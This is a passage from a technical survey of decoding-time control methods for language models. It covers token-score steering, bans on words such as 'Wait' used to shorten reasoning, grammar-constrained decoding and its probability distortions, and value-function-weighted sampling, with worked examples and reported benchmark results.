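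Trache used an automatic classifier to score answers for six kinds of toxicity, then measured how far the scores were from those of an answer the user had accepted. With a = 2.2, the version with both prompts reduced the average distance by 12.65%, and the version with only the hostile prompt reduced it by 9.58%. The two-prompt version also kept accuracy on a general knowledge test within 1% of the base model's, while the other lost more. A positive target evidently helps, since avoiding hostility does not specify what the answer should be like instead.

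Weak settings worsened the results, increasing the distance at a = 0.25 by 8.65% with both prompts and by 15.28% with one. Trache suggests that a weak signal cannot overcome the model's usual tendencies, but that would better explain no change than a worse result. The best result came at the highest strength tested, so the experiment does not show which strength is best.

### SWAI: a table of scores from labelled text

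SWAI, a method by An and colleagues, returns to a fixed score for each token but calculates it from data, and it needs no extra model during generation. For each target class, such as polite text, it counts how often each token appears in texts of that class and in all other texts. The raw score s(v) is the log-odds of token v in the target texts minus its log-odds in the rest, with a little smoothing to prevent division by zero.

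Rare tokens can have extreme scores by chance, so SWAI divides each score by an estimate of its standard error:

z(v) = s(v) / √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the token's smoothed counts in the two groups. Suppose each group contains 100,000 tokens. A word that occurs 100 times in polite texts and 20 times in the other group gets a z-score of 6.5. A word that occurs 5 times in polite texts and once in the other group has the same ratio but gets a z-score of only 1.5, because six occurrences are weak evidence.

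During generation, SWAI takes the 100 tokens with the highest logits, ranks them by z-score, and adds 1.5 to the logits of the top half. This makes each token in the top half about 4.5 times as likely relative to the tokens that were not raised. If the running example had only its four candidates and "expert" and "adult" formed the top half, the probability of "idiot" would fall from 0.206 to 0.056. The restriction to 100 candidates keeps the method from forcing in words that make no sense at that point.

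Half of the candidates receive the bonus at every step, even when few of them relate to the target. In the politeness experiments, 28% to 36% of the favoured tokens were not in the score table. A strongly polite word also receives the same bonus as a barely polite one.

An and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite news articles at an elementary, intermediate or advanced reading level, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the results. The text matched the requested level in 84.53% of cases with SWAI and 37.11% with an instruction. For three levels of politeness, the figures were 77.20% and 56.70%.

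Ablations show that the score table is responsible for the control. Shuffling the scores among the tokens lowered reading-level accuracy by 28 to 46 points, and using the table for advanced text to produce elementary text lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 9.5%. Accuracy also varied with the size of the bonus. It was 64.67% at 1, peaked at 1.5 and declined at 2 and 2.5, much as steering vectors lose their effect when they are too strong.

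The comparison with prompting is weaker than it looks because An and colleagues used the version of Llama without instruction training, whereas operators normally deploy models with it. The prompted model's score of 37.11% is close to the one third expected from random guessing among three levels, which mostly shows that a model without instruction training ignores instructions.

The comparison with other control methods also has gaps. The DExperts baseline produced the same reading level whichever level was requested, which suggests a poor set-up more than a limit of the method. The main tables contain no activation-steering baseline. An and colleagues criticize activation steering for putting fluency and reasoning at risk, but their experiments do not test this. Nor do the experiments show that a score table controls reading level better than the vectors Braun and colleagues used to steer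 readability.

Human readers confirmed the effect, but at a lower rate. Three annotators recognized the intended reading level in 78% of elementary, 63% of intermediate and 73% of advanced texts. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 17 texts per level.

Results were also weaker for attributes other than reading level. On politeness, steering raised perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is to a language model. On toxicity, recall, the share of texts in which the judge recognized the intended class, was only 38.46%. Text written in simple words can also be wrong. A published sample of elementary text about the Amazon says that rainforests do not exist only in Africa, and then places the others "in other parts of Africa".

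### What a list of words misses

In SWAI's toxicity table, "you" has the highest score, ahead of every swear word. The top 50 tokens also include "her", "black", "woman" and the names of several body parts. All these words are common in abusive comments, but most sentences that contain them are harmless. In the politeness table, "you" ranks fifth among the polite tokens. A word's score reflects the texts in which it appeared, so it can change sign from one collection of texts to another.

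A method that makes such words less likely may get in the way of useful answers. Trache gives the example of a patient who has to name body parts to describe symptoms. Under SWAI, steering towards non-toxic text would tend to withhold the bonus from these words in medical advice as well as in abuse.

Scoring words individually can also miss meaning that is spread over several tokens. "Would you please learn to read?" is rude, yet "Would", "you" and "please" are among the six highest-scoring tokens for politeness. GeDi and DExperts can do better because their extra models take all the text so far as input. But they still adjust one word at a time, and the insult may not be recognizable until "read", when most of the sentence has already been generated.

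A list of penalized words can also fail because it omits synonyms. Lowering the score of "idiot" by 3 makes every other word in the running example 24% more likely, and it would do the same for any insult the operator left off the list.

A list must also cover every way a word can appear as tokens. A vocabulary usually has separate entries for "wait", "Wait" and the same word with a space in front. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, search the whole vocabulary for tokens that contain a listed word, then remove false matches such as "Ohio" for "oh" by hand.

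Words of several tokens require a different rule. In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) block the last token of a listed word only after the model has produced the earlier ones. If "Alternatively" consists of three tokens, the first two remain available for other words. But the rule matches only the listed token sequence, so the model can still write the word by splitting it into different tokens.

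### Suppressing "Wait" to shorten reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, in which they often keep checking a result that is already correct. These checks tend to start with words such as "Wait", "Hmm" or "Alternatively". Suppressing these words is a demanding test of word-level control, because the operator wants to reduce the checking itself, which can also occur without them.

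Wang and colleagues call their version NoWait. They compiled a list of 17 words, including "but", "however", "check" and "maybe", from frequent words in 32 runs of the model QwQ-32B on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. During generation, they set the logits of all matching tokens to a large negative value.

Across three models and three mathematics competitions, the output became 13% to 31% shorter. Changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of 6. The evidence for shorter output is much stronger than the evidence for higher accuracy. On AIME 2025, QwQ-32B used 31% fewer tokens and its accuracy rose from 66.67% to 68.00%, but that is only two more correct answers in 150, and the word list came from the same competition.

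Some models lost more accuracy on visual problems. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking wrote 60% less on EMMA-mini, a difficult test, but its accuracy dropped from 34.75% to 27.50%.

Yu and colleagues asked whether the words are necessary for reasoning. Using two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, they compared a ban on a longer list of words with an instruction to avoid the same words. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of first answers that were correct without a change, with the ban and with the instruction, in that order.

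| Test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 28.0 / 28.5 / 33.1 | 63.7 / 66.0 / 61.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 7.7 / 8.9 / 9.4 | 38.7 / 41.5 / 32.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 15.1 / 10.1 / 6.7 | 21.6 / 23.4 / 23.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.6 / 75.6 / 78.2 | 91.2 / 89.5 / 87.7 |

Banning reflection words helped the larger model on three of four tests but harmed the smaller one on both mathematics sets. Banning random words did worse, so the choice of words matters. However, the researchers limited each answer to 4,096 tokens, so part of the gain may come from shorter answers finishing within the limit rather than from better reasoning.

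The ban reliably controlled the listed words but left most of the reflection in place. GPT-5.4-mini, used as a judge, classified answers as reflective if they contained checking or reconsideration. On GSM8K, almost all of the 7B model's reflective answers remained reflective under the ban. One answer contained an acknowledged misunderstanding and a second reading of the problem, but none of the listed words. The instruction removed much of the reflection on GSM8K, but it controlled the words less reliably, and on MMLU-Pro it sometimes made "wait" more frequent.

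More selective versions suppress a word only some of the time. *SteadyThought* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes TIP, which lowers the logits of switching words for a limited stretch after each new thought and then restores them. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) blocks "wait" only when the word's probability is below a threshold, because checks that merely confirm a correct step tend to start with a less probable word than other checks do. With thresholds under 0.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote shorter answers and performed better.

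A moderate fixed penalty already has some of this selectivity, unlike a complete ban, which removes a word however probable it is. A bias of −3 lowers the probability of "Wait" from 30% to 2%, but a probability of 90% falls only to 31%.

### Word bans and steering vectors on the same questions

Researchers have also tried to shorten reasoning through hidden states. The survey *Don't Overthink It* (2025) covers several such methods, including SEAL by Chen and colleagues. SEAL uses a steering vector, but building it still depends on a list of words such as "Wait". *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) explains that SEAL divides solutions into paragraphs and uses these keywords to sort them into reflection, changes of approach and ordinary steps. It then builds a difference-of-means vector towards ordinary steps from the hidden states at the ends of the paragraphs, and adds this vector at every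 paragraph break during generation.

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) builds a vector using two trained models, one that describes a hidden state in words and another that turns the description back into a hidden state. At 35 points in one solution where the model was about to doubt itself, Vitenko edited the description to replace the predicted doubt with a plain continuation. The vector is the average difference between the states rebuilt from the edited and original descriptions. Vitenko adds it at paragraph breaks after the first 256 tokens.

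He then ran several methods on the same 400 mathematics questions with Qwen3-1.7B, four times each.

| Method | Where it acts | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word ban everywhere | Logits | 30.5% | −5.06 |
| Word ban at paragraph breaks | Logits | 24.8% | −2.62 |
| SEAL, tuned | Hidden states | 18.6% | −1.75 |
| VERS, half strength | Hidden states | 29.8% | −1.62 |
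| VERS, full strength | Hidden states | 32.2% | −3.12 |
| DEER | Decides when to stop | 37.6% | −2.94 |

Limiting the ban to paragraph breaks halved the loss of accuracy, probably because words such as "but" have ordinary uses within a paragraph. Half-strength VERS saved more than this limited ban, and its accuracy was 1 point higher, although the 95% interval for that difference runs from −0.38 to +2.38. DEER saved the most. It tries out a short answer at each "Wait" and ends the reasoning when the model is confident enough, without changing any word scores.

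VERS did not keep its advantage on 128 harder competition problems. With Qwen3-8B, the ban at paragraph breaks reduced token use by 13.1% and accuracy by 2.6 points, while VERS reduced them by 11.1% and 3.2 points, and SEAL by 6.3% and 2.1 points. With the 1.7B model, the ban and VERS both reduced token use by 13% to 14% and accuracy by about 7 points. These results do not favour either kind of method, and Vitenko tested his own method against the others on a single family of models.

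They also help explain why NoWait appeared to do almost no harm in the tests by Wang and colleagues, whose text models were far larger than Qwen3-1.7B. Yu and colleagues likewise found that bans harmed mathematics performance more in the smaller of two models.

A short prompt asking for concise solutions was a strong alternative to VERS. On the full GSM8K test, the prompt saved 34.9% of tokens with almost no change in accuracy, while VERS saved 45.8% but lost 0.82 points of accuracy. On questions the model had not previously solved every time, the prompt raised accuracy by 2.64 points, while VERS left it about the same. In RealControlBench, instructions shortened reasoning more than steering did.

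Neither logit-level control nor activation steering fully controls the behaviour behind the words. Vitenko found that a model under a word ban carried out its checks in Chinese, and full-strength VERS made the 1.7B model switch into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at the hard problems. In a separate test, VERS and an ordinary difference-of-means vector each removed about 90% of the paragraphs that opened with English words of doubt, but VERS shortened the median reasoning by 55% and the other vector by 27%. Counting words like "Wait" is therefore a poor way to measure how much checking remains.

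Some of the lost checks were useful. On MATH-500, VERS did not reduce accuracy on the easiest level but reduced it by 8.2 points on the hardest. Peng and colleagues criticize word suppression and SEAL because both discourage a change of approach even when the current one is wrong. A method that could distinguish useful checks from unnecessary ones should do better, but this has proved difficult. Vitenko trained a probe that ranked a paragraph break before a useful check above another break 84% of the time, yet two attempts at selective steering did not improve the balance between length and accuracy.

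Peng and colleagues instead use suppression to prepare training data. They block words such as "wait" and "but" after a thought, let the model finish, and keep the continuation only if it reaches the correct answer. They then train the model to prefer these continuations to its original digressions. Averaged over four tests, this training cut Qwen3-8B's token use by 34.5% and raised its accuracy by 4 points, but each model needs a new round of training.

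## Forbidding words outright to guarantee a format

A ban on "Wait" blocks the same tokens at every step. A booking system that passes its replies to another program needs the set of blocked tokens, called a mask, to change as the text grows, because a reply must end with a closing bracket but can't start with one. Constrained decoding recalculates the mask before every token, so it can guarantee the format of the finished text.

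### How a mask follows the text

The operator first defines which outputs are valid. An incremental parser then checks whether a piece of text could begin a valid output. The sampling program uses this parser to block every next token that would make a valid output impossible (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*).

Suppose the booking system accepts only replies from `{"seats": 1}` to `{"seats": 9}`, and each piece of such a reply is one token.

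| Text so far | Tokens allowed next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | `{"seats":` |
| `{"seats":` | A digit from 1 to 9 |
| `{"seats": 4` | `}` |
| `{"seats": 4}` | The end marker |

This format needs only a finite automaton, a fixed set of states with the tokens that lead from one to the next. Program code and nested data need a grammar, a set of rules for building valid texts, because the parser must also track which brackets are still open.

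With x for the text so far, the masked probability of an allowed token v is

p_mask(v | x) = p(v | x) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum of p(u | x) over all allowed tokens u

The mask sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and divides the rest by Z, the total probability of the allowed tokens. If the base model follows `{"seats":` with "4" at 0.5, "four" at 0.3, "2" at 0.1 and "12" at 0.1, and the format allows only "4" and "2", then Z is 0.6. The mask raises "4" to 0.833 and "2" to 0.167.

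A short proof shows that every completed output is valid. The empty text can be extended to a valid output, and each allowed token keeps that possible. The parser allows the end marker only when the text is already valid, so any output that reaches the end marker is valid. This holds for any model and any prompt. It also holds for greedy decoding and top-k sampling, provided the program applies the mask before it filters the candidates. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) lists both among the compatible methods.

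Checking the whole vocabulary at every step would be slow, so most tools do part of the work in advance. In *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) report that their tool does this preparation 17.71 times as fast as earlier tools, without slowing generation.

### What breaks the guarantee

The proof covers only outputs that reach the end marker. If a length limit stops the model after `{"seats": 4`, the receiving program gets an unfinished reply. Long text fields make this more likely, because a grammar that allows any text between two quotation marks never forces the model to write the second one.

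A mismatch with the tokeniser can also cause errors. Grammars usually describe characters, but a single token may contain both a closing quotation mark and a closing bracket. A tool that expects them separately may block a valid token. If the tool uses a different model's vocabulary, it matches token numbers to the wrong text, so the format is no longer guaranteed.

The grammar may be wrong or incomplete. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* tested masking tools on 9,558 real-world schemas for JSON, a common format for structured data. A schema lists the fields a reply must contain and the type of each. Some popular tools covered only about 50% of the schemas. Checking finished replies and returning any errors to the model covered 95% and typically added one to three seconds per schema. This method doesn't guarantee the format, but an operator with a complicated schema may get more usable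 replies from it.

In practice, masks do not always produce valid output. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested six models with downloadable weights on four formats. With masking, 92.2% of outputs were valid overall, up from 55.7% without it, but only 81.4% of LaTeX outputs were valid. The limit of 8,192 tokens per answer may explain part of the shortfall.

### A valid reply can still be wrong

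The booking grammar allows only numbers from 1 to 9, so if a customer asks for 12 seats, the model can't give the correct reply. It has to write a wrong number, which the receiving program accepts without an error. Without the mask, a reply of 12 would have failed the format check, and someone might have noticed. The operator could avoid this by adding a valid reply that means "none of these".

Even when a grammar allows the right answer, it cannot ensure that the model gives it. For example, `{"seats": 3}` is valid even if the customer asked for two seats, and a text field can contain an insult or a dangerous instruction. No parser can decide whether an arbitrary sentence is true or safe, so safety filters rely on learned scores.

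Lee and colleagues found an extreme case when they tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano on mathematics problems under an XML grammar. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. Its accuracy was 29.5%, while the older GPT-5-nano reached 86.7% with the same prompt and grammar. Without the mask that enforced the grammar, using XML barely reduced GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy.

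*The Constraint Tax* (2026) reports a similar problem in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. In a calendar task, every reply matched the schema with or without masking, but masking lowered the share of replies that carried out the right action by 43.5 percentage points. Counting valid replies would not have revealed this loss. The mask itself probably didn't cause so large a drop, because a mask for the same schema would have had almost nothing to remove. The masked and unmasked tests ran on different software, and the masking software may have required a stricter layout than the schema did.

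### How masking shifts the probabilities

A mask can also change which valid output the model produces. Suppose a grammar allows two first tokens, A and B, and the base model gives each a probability of 0.5. Only 1% of the model's continuations would be valid after A, compared with 99% after B.

| First token | Base model | Continuations that end valid | Step-by-step mask | Base model restricted to valid outputs |
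|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1% | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.50 | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 |

The last column shows the result of letting the base model write freely and discarding every invalid output. Valid outputs starting with A would make up 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 of all outputs, and valid outputs starting with B would make up 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, so 1% of the valid outputs would start with A. Under a step-by-step mask, the model still starts with A half the time, because a valid ending exists after either token. Once the model has written A, the mask forces it into continuations it would almost never have chosen.

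KL divergence from the base model measures this distortion. Half of the base model's outputs are invalid here, so any method that produces only valid outputs must have a divergence of at least 0.69 nats. Step-by-step masking has a divergence of 2.31 nats if the mask removes all the invalid outputs at the second token.

Park and colleagues demonstrated the effect on Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. They asked it for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time without a mask. They then applied a grammar that accepted only 00000 and every five-digit string beginning with 1. Only 30% of the masked outputs ended in 1. The model began with 0 about half the time, after which the grammar allowed only 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) calculates the effect of the same grammar on a model that assigns all strings equal probability. The mask gives 00000 a probability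 of 1/2, although it is only one of 17 valid strings.

The exact correction multiplies each token's probability by h, the chance that the base model would go on to finish with a valid output:

corrected p(v | x) = p(v | x) · h(x followed by v) / h(x)

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves this rule and calls h the survival probability. h is the value function for a reward of 1 for a valid output and 0 for an invalid one. An ordinary mask replaces h with 1 whenever a valid ending exists, even if that ending is improbable. The exact h is rarely available because it depends on the probabilities of all possible continuations.

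Masking does little harm when the model would have followed the format anyway. According to *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), Reddy and colleagues (2026) showed that the distortion depends on how much probability the model gives to the words the mask allows. An operator should therefore describe the format in the prompt even when a mask enforces it. Lee and colleagues left masking without such a description out of their comparison because it produced incoherent text.

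### Two ways to correct the bias

The simplest exact method is to generate whole answers without a mask and discard the invalid ones. This takes two attempts on average in the example with A and B, but a thousand if only one output in a thousand is valid. Grammar-aligned decoding and sequential Monte Carlo are meant to approximate the same result with fewer attempts.

Park and colleagues use the term "grammar-aligned decoding" for the goal of sampling from the base model restricted to valid outputs. Their algorithm, ASAp, estimates h from its own earlier samples for the same prompt. For the first sample, it applies an ordinary mask. Suppose that sample begins with A, and the parser blocks 99% of the probability at the next token. ASAp records that A leads to a valid output at most 1% of the time. In the next sample, A has a weight of 0.5 × 0.01 and B still has 0.5 × 1, so the probability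 of A falls to about 1%. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the exact values as the number of samples grows.

ASAp can converge slowly. The researchers drew 2,000 samples per method from Mistral-7B for each of 36 problems, and on some problems ASAp had barely approached its target by the end. It produced correct programs 38% more often than masking on 15 problems about operations on binary numbers, but 73% less often on the text-editing problems that both methods could solve. On one problem, 1,588 of ASAp's samples were correct and only 12 of the masked ones, while on another the counts were 69 and 363. ASAp doesn't help an operator who needs one answer to each new prompt, because its first sample is an ordinary masked one.

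Sequential Monte Carlo corrects the bias within a single run by writing several answers in parallel. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, repeat three steps:

1. Extend each unfinished answer by one token, using the mask.
2. Multiply the answer's weight by Z, the probability that the mask left in place at that step.
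3. When the weights have become very uneven, draw a new set of answers in proportion to them, so that promising answers are copied and unpromising ones disappear.

If we sample ten answers in the earlier example, about five begin with A and five with B. At the second token, the weight of each A answer falls to 0.01 and the weight of each B answer to 0.99. Each redrawn answer then has about a 1% chance of beginning with A. The correction is approximate because all ten original answers might begin with A by chance.

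The weights can also include checks that are too slow to run on every possible token, such as executing a half-written program to see whether it crashes. Loula and colleagues tested the full method with ten parallel answers. The scores in the table range from 0 to 1 and measure drug-likeness for the molecules and accuracy for the other tasks.

| Task | Model alone | Mask | Mask with corrected weights | Full method |
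|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the goal of a plan | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.083 | 0.419 |
| Designing molecules | 0.132 | 0.189 | 0.228 | 0.577 |
| Data-science programs | 0.213 | not used | not used | 0.407 |
| Database queries | 0.531 | 0.559 | 0.597 | 0.620 |

Correcting the mask's bias improved results on molecules and database queries by only about four points. The additional checks and redrawing the answers produced larger gains. A developer with a good test of the content should therefore expect to gain more from running it during generation than from correcting the mask alone. The checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token, but the model also has to write ten answers instead of one. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same software to small language models, using constraints that an output either meets or fails.

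A developer willing to retrain the model can also keep the mask on during training. *GrammarRL* (2026) does this and rewards whole outputs, so that the model learns to choose well among the tokens the grammar allows.

### Do strict formats harm reasoning?

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, compared models that had to answer in formats such as JSON with the same models answering freely. They reported significant losses in reasoning, with larger losses under stricter formats. Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, disputed this on behalf of .txt, which makes structured-output software. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, an independent follow-up, found his reply compelling. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, most of the reported loss came from poor prompts, unequal comparisons and misuse of a second model to extract the answers. The follow-up still found that structured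 output can reduce performance.

The dispute combined two changes that usually occur together: asking for a format in the prompt and enforcing it by masking tokens during decoding. Lee and colleagues separated them by running the same prompts with and without the mask. On average, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant loss or gain, 36 already showed it without the mask.

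Some effects of masking are larger than the averages show. The table gives accuracy on mathematics problems with JSON, averaged over several prompts. Masking reduced accuracy more in this combination than in most others.

| Model | No format | JSON requested | JSON requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.4% | 77.6% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0% | 74.9% | 68.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 91.4% | 86.7% | 87.5% |
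| Olmo 3 7B | 90.5% | 84.2% | 80.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 67.4% | 55.5% | 44.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 71.7% | 70.7% | 70.8% |

Enforcement nearly doubled the loss for both Qwen models and SmolLM3, so it is fair to attribute the loss to the prompt on average, but not in every case.

One reason for the loss seems to be that models reason less when they have to write in a format. Structured answers were shorter than free-form ones in 71% of comparisons, and correct answers most often turned into wrong ones where the length changed most. Quality also fell in writing tasks. Requesting LaTeX lowered Qwen3-32B's writing score from 56.7 to 49.9, and removing the markup before judging did not restore the score.

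Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, defend masking by proving that it cannot lower the probability of a correct answer that the grammar allows, provided the prompt and chain of reasoning are fixed. Masking divides the answer's probability by the product of the Z values, where Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step. Each Z is at most 1, so dividing by them either raises the answer's probability or leaves it unchanged.

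The proof is compatible with the distortion described earlier because the two arguments compare masking with different baselines. Suppose the correct answer begins with B and has a probability of 0.30 under the base model. Masking raises this only slightly, to 0.303, whereas an exact correction, which restricts the base model to valid outputs, would raise it to 0.60.

The proof is consistent with the losses in Lee and colleagues' tests. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer in the wrong format as a failure, since a program could not read it, while Lee and colleagues gave credit for correct answers in any format. Lee and colleagues' masks also covered the reasoning, where the proof does not apply. Nguyen and colleagues accept that a constraint on reasoning can help or hurt, depending on which lines of thought it removes. Their stricter scoring is more relevant to an operator whose software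 rejects malformed replies. Without a mask, 44.3% of the outputs in Lee and colleagues' main tests were malformed.

In one of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, one model reasoned freely about a puzzle and a second model wrote out only the answer. Masking disallowed tokens while the second model wrote improved accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points for all six models that did the reasoning. The masks enforced the format and excluded impossible answers, for example by requiring the right data type or length.

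Model size and training also matter. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) finds that JSON does not harm strong models with capacity to spare, and cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a format request did little or no harm to the newer commercial models Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano. But masks do not always harm small models. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) reports that a grammar matching the target programming language helped Gemma-2-2B more than the much larger Qwen-2.5-32B.

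The most reliable remedy is to let the model reason before the format applies. When Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then convert the answer in a second call, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell in 2. This two-call method uses roughly twice as many tokens. Hidden reasoning before a structured answer improved results in 43 comparisons but worsened them in 11. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) avoids the second call by leaving the mask off until the model writes a trigger token.

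### Why steering cannot give the same guarantee

Activation steering can make a format more likely, but it cannot guarantee it. A steering vector changes the logits by finite amounts, so the softmax still gives every token with a finite logit a probability above zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the logits approach fixed values as the steering strength grows, so even unlimited strength would not help. The risk also grows with the length of the text. If each token has a 0.1% chance of breaking the format, a 500-token answer has a 39% chance of at least one error.

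Masking and steering differ most clearly when a reply must end with a fixed sentence. Steering never produced that sentence in Cai and colleagues' tests. A mask can block the end-of-sequence token until the model has written the sentence, so every reply that finishes within the length limit contains it.

In principle, steering could reduce the distortion a mask causes by making valid tokens more likely before masking. An instruction in the prompt does the same, and it worked far better than steering in Cai and colleagues' format tests.

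## Weighting each word by a forecast of how the answer will end

A trained network can estimate how safe or polite an unfinished answer will turn out to be, which a parser cannot check. Several decoding methods use such an estimate, called a value function, to make promising tokens more likely or to block unpromising ones.

### Trading reward against distance from the base model

Suppose a reward r(y) scores every finished answer y, for example 1 if the answer is safe and 0 if it isn't. A method that pursued only this reward could return the same bland sentence to every question. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model p, and look for the distribution q over answers that maximizes

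average of r under q − (1/λ) · KL(q ‖ p)

A larger λ shrinks the penalty, so the reward has more influence. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train a model on people's preferences, optimizes the same objective by changing the model's weights.

The solution is the tilted distribution, which multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by an exponential of the reward and rescales the results to sum to one:

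p*(y) = p(y) · exp(λ r(y)) / Z, where Z is the sum of p(y) · exp(λ r(y)) over all answers

A short calculation shows that no other distribution does better. Taking logarithms gives λ r(y) = log(p*(y) / p(y)) + log Z. If we substitute this for the reward, the objective becomes

(1/λ) · (log Z − KL(q ‖ p*))

Z does not depend on q, and the divergence is zero only when q equals p*, so p* is the unique best choice.

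Even this optimum can favour the worse of two answers. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, point out that it inherits the base model's biases, however accurate the reward. Suppose the base model gives a probability of 0.8 to an answer with a reward of 0.5, and 0.2 to a better answer with a reward of 0.7. With λ = 5, the reward raises the better answer's odds by a factor of exp(1), or about 2.7, but the worse answer was four times as likely to begin with and still appears 60% of the time. The better answer becomes the more likely one only when λ exceeds 6.9.

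### From finished answers to the next token

Nobody can calculate Z for whole answers. GPT-2's vocabulary alone allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, therefore apply the same trade-off to one token at a time. They replace the reward with V(v), the expected final reward if token v comes next and the base model writes the rest. The same algebra then gives

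new p(v) ∝ p(v) · exp(λ V(v))

The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to sum to one, this time over the vocabulary only. The method adds λV(v) to each token's logit, so it works like a logit bias that depends on the context.

Suppose a model is continuing "You are an", and the chance V of a polite ending is 0.98 after "expert", 0.95 after "adult", 0.30 after "idiot" and 0.90 after "apple". The table applies the exponential tilt with λ = 5, a filter that removes every token with V below 0.5, and a rule that multiplies each token's probability by V.

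| Next token | Base | V | Tilt, λ = 5 | Filter at 0.5 | Multiplied by V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| expert | 0.560 | 0.98 | 0.734 | 0.705 | 0.660 |
| adult | 0.206 | 0.95 | 0.232 | 0.259 | 0.235 |
| idiot | 0.206 | 0.30 | 0.009 | 0 | 0.074 |
| apple | 0.028 | 0.90 | 0.024 | 0.035 | 0.030 |

The tilt multiplies the weight of "expert" by exp(4.9), or 134, and the weight of "idiot" by only exp(1.5), or 4.5. It raises the average value of the next token from 0.831 to 0.965, at a KL divergence of 0.195. The filter raises the average slightly more, to 0.969, at a KL divergence of 0.231.

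Tilting whole answers gives different token probabilities from the token-by-token rule. For a reward of 0 or 1, it gives each next token a weight of 1 + V(exp(λ) − 1). With λ = 5, this leaves "idiot" at a probability of 0.075, compared with 0.009 under the token-by-token rule. The probability is higher because tilting whole answers also controls the later tokens, and 30% of the base model's continuations after "idiot" end politely. The token-by-token rule weights each token as if the base model would write the rest alone. As λ grows, the whole-answer weights become proportional to V, which gives the last column of the table. Weighting by V is also the exact correction for a format mask, where V is the chance of a valid ending.

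Einbinder and colleagues prove that if the average value of the next token stays at or above some level at every step, the average reward of the finished answers does too. The reverse does not hold, so control at every token is stricter than the original problem requires.

### Learning to forecast

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) starts from Bayes' rule. The probability of a token, given that the finished text will have some attribute, is proportional to the token's base probability times the probability that the text will have the attribute if that token comes next. This is the rule in the last column. Yang and Klein estimate the probability of the attribute with a classifier trained on incomplete texts, each labelled by whether the full text has the attribute. A formal sentence of 20 tokens provides 20 training examples, one for each point where it could be cut off, all labelled "formal".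 GeDi instead scores how well the text up to the newest word fits each class.

A forecast lets FUDGE prepare for a requirement several words ahead. Yang and Klein gave GPT-2 Medium the first line of each of Shakespeare's 154 closing sonnet couplets and used FUDGE to control how it wrote the second. The second line had to have ten syllables in the right metre, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. In one line that had to rhyme with "fear", FUDGE could have written "clear" after seven syllables, but it wrote "pretty" first so that "clear" fell on the tenth.

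FUDGE met all the requirements in 44% of cases, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and none for GPT-2 alone. PPLM, an early method that shifts hidden states to raise a small classifier's score, also failed every time. Yang and Klein suspect that information about metre and rhyme is hard to extract from the last hidden layer, so PPLM's failure is weak evidence about steering towards simpler properties. Control also made the text somewhat worse by automatic measures, as a grammar score fell from 0.52 to 0.44 and perplexity rose from 44 to 71. The test is narrow, since Shakespeare's own lines passed the checker only 45% of the time.

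Yang and Klein also acknowledge that FUDGE cannot guarantee that the text will have the desired attribute, because FUDGE's classifier makes errors and the method considers only the 200 most likely tokens. Metre and rhyme can be checked word by word, so a hard constraint could enforce them every time. A forecast is more useful for formality or topic, which no simple rule defines.

Mudgal and colleagues show that this kind of training also yields the value function for the exponential tilt, as long as the base model wrote the training texts. They train a network to predict the final reward from each unfinished text by minimizing the squared error. If safe answers get a reward of 1 and unsafe ones get 0, and seven out of ten continuations of the same text end safely, the prediction with the smallest squared error is 0.7, which is the value of that text.

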